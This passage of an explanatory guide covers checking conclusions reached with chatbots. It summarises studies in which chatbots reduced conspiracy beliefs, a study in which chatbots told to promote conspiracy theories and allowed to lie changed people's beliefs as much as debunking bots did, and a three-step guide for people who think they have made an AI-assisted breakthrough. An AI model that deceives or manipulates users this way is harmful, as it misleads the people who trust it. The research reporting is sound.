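- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had a chatbot fact-check claims of fraud in the 2020 US election with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. Their confidence fell, and it fell furthest among the strongest believers.
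- ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports lasting reductions too.

Some of these studies share authors, so Nyhan's replications are the more independent support, even though he has only described them to a reporter.

The most important follow-up, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In the study, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Half the chatbots had instructions to argue against the theory and half to argue for it, with permission to lie. Both kinds changed people's beliefs substantially, and the chatbots arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage. People rated the chatbots that promoted the theory as more informative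 and more collaborative.

However, arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for it, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote a theory, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one. Newer models with such safeguards may therefore favour the truth in a way older ones didn't.

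Still, feeling convinced by a chatbot is poor evidence that it is right. In the debunking studies, researchers who already knew the answer told the model which side to argue. The theories were also famous, with years of published rebuttals for the model to draw on. Neither is true of the planner's shop or a suspicion about a colleague. A chatbot can partly test a claim about public facts if the user asks for accurate evidence and then opens the sources. For a private claim, it can help design a test, but someone else has to look at the result.

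### A guide for people who think they have made a breakthrough

By 2025 many people with stories like Brooks's were sending their theories to scientists and online forums. One response was *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a three-step guide that eggsyntax posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

1. **Ask a strong model that has never seen the idea.** Use a new account, or turn off all memory and personal settings. Decide how much weight to give the answer before you read it. Attach a document with the idea and the evidence, don't say it's yours, and ask whether it is valid and new, whether the maths is correct, and how probable each explanation of the project is.
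2. **Test it.** Write a specific hypothesis with numbers in it, design an experiment that would expose it if it were false, publish the prediction and the planned analysis in advance, and then run the experiment.
3. **Ask people.** Write the shortest and plainest version you can, include the test results, leave out any praise of yourself, and politely ask for feedback.

The guide also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which could easily persuade you to dismiss the criticism. Brooks did this and was lucky that ChatGPT eventually agreed with it.

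Forum commenter Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment, and that such strict rules could look like a way to exclude outsiders. Steiner would rather ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has done the work needed to make the idea useful to others. Steiner is right about science in general, but eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled would use any exception to get around the rule, and for them the stricter rule is probably better. Someone with a sound observational study can explain to a scientist why it needed no experiment.

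The suggested prompt mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing real research, which may make the model more likely to reject your theory. You can check how much by sending the same prompt with a serious paper that is too recent for the model to have learned from. If the model rejects that too, its verdict on your theory is weak evidence. The guide's model recommendations, from September 2025, are out of date.

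Its second step doesn't apply to pure mathematics, as eggsyntax acknowledges. A formal proof can replace the experiment there if an expert confirms that it proves the intended statement.

### How much checking is worth it

Checks take time and money, and most conclusions don't need all seven. The amount of checking should depend on how serious a mistake would be and how easily you could undo it.

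The planner is now 60% sure that the shop is sound. Suppose a sound shop would be worth $30,000 and an unsound one would lose $40,000 (all these figures are invented). Opening without further checks is then worth 0.6 × $30,000 − 0.4 × $40,000, or $2,000 on average, which is only a weak reason to open.

The planner could first ask for deposits, a test that 60% of sound plans and 15% of unsound ones would pass, and open only if it succeeds. There is a 0.4 × 0.85 = 34% chance that the plan is unsound and the test catches it, which saves $40,000. There is also a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance that the plan is sound and the test wrongly stops it, which gives up $30,000. On average the test is worth

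0.34 × $40,000 − 0.24 × $30,000 = $6,400

The planner could reasonably spend up to that amount on collecting deposits, which is over three times what the shop was worth without the test. If the planner could instead rent a market stall for a month and risk only $200, elaborate checks would be a waste, because running the stall would itself test the idea.

The same reasoning applies when the harm from a mistake can't be measured in money. If the team leader wants to announce changes earlier, a fresh conversation is more than enough checking, since the worst outcome is a few dull emails. Before moving someone to another job because they are "a Guardian", the leader should keep a prediction log and talk to the person. With a medical or legal decision, a qualified person should see the facts before you act, even if several models give the same answer.
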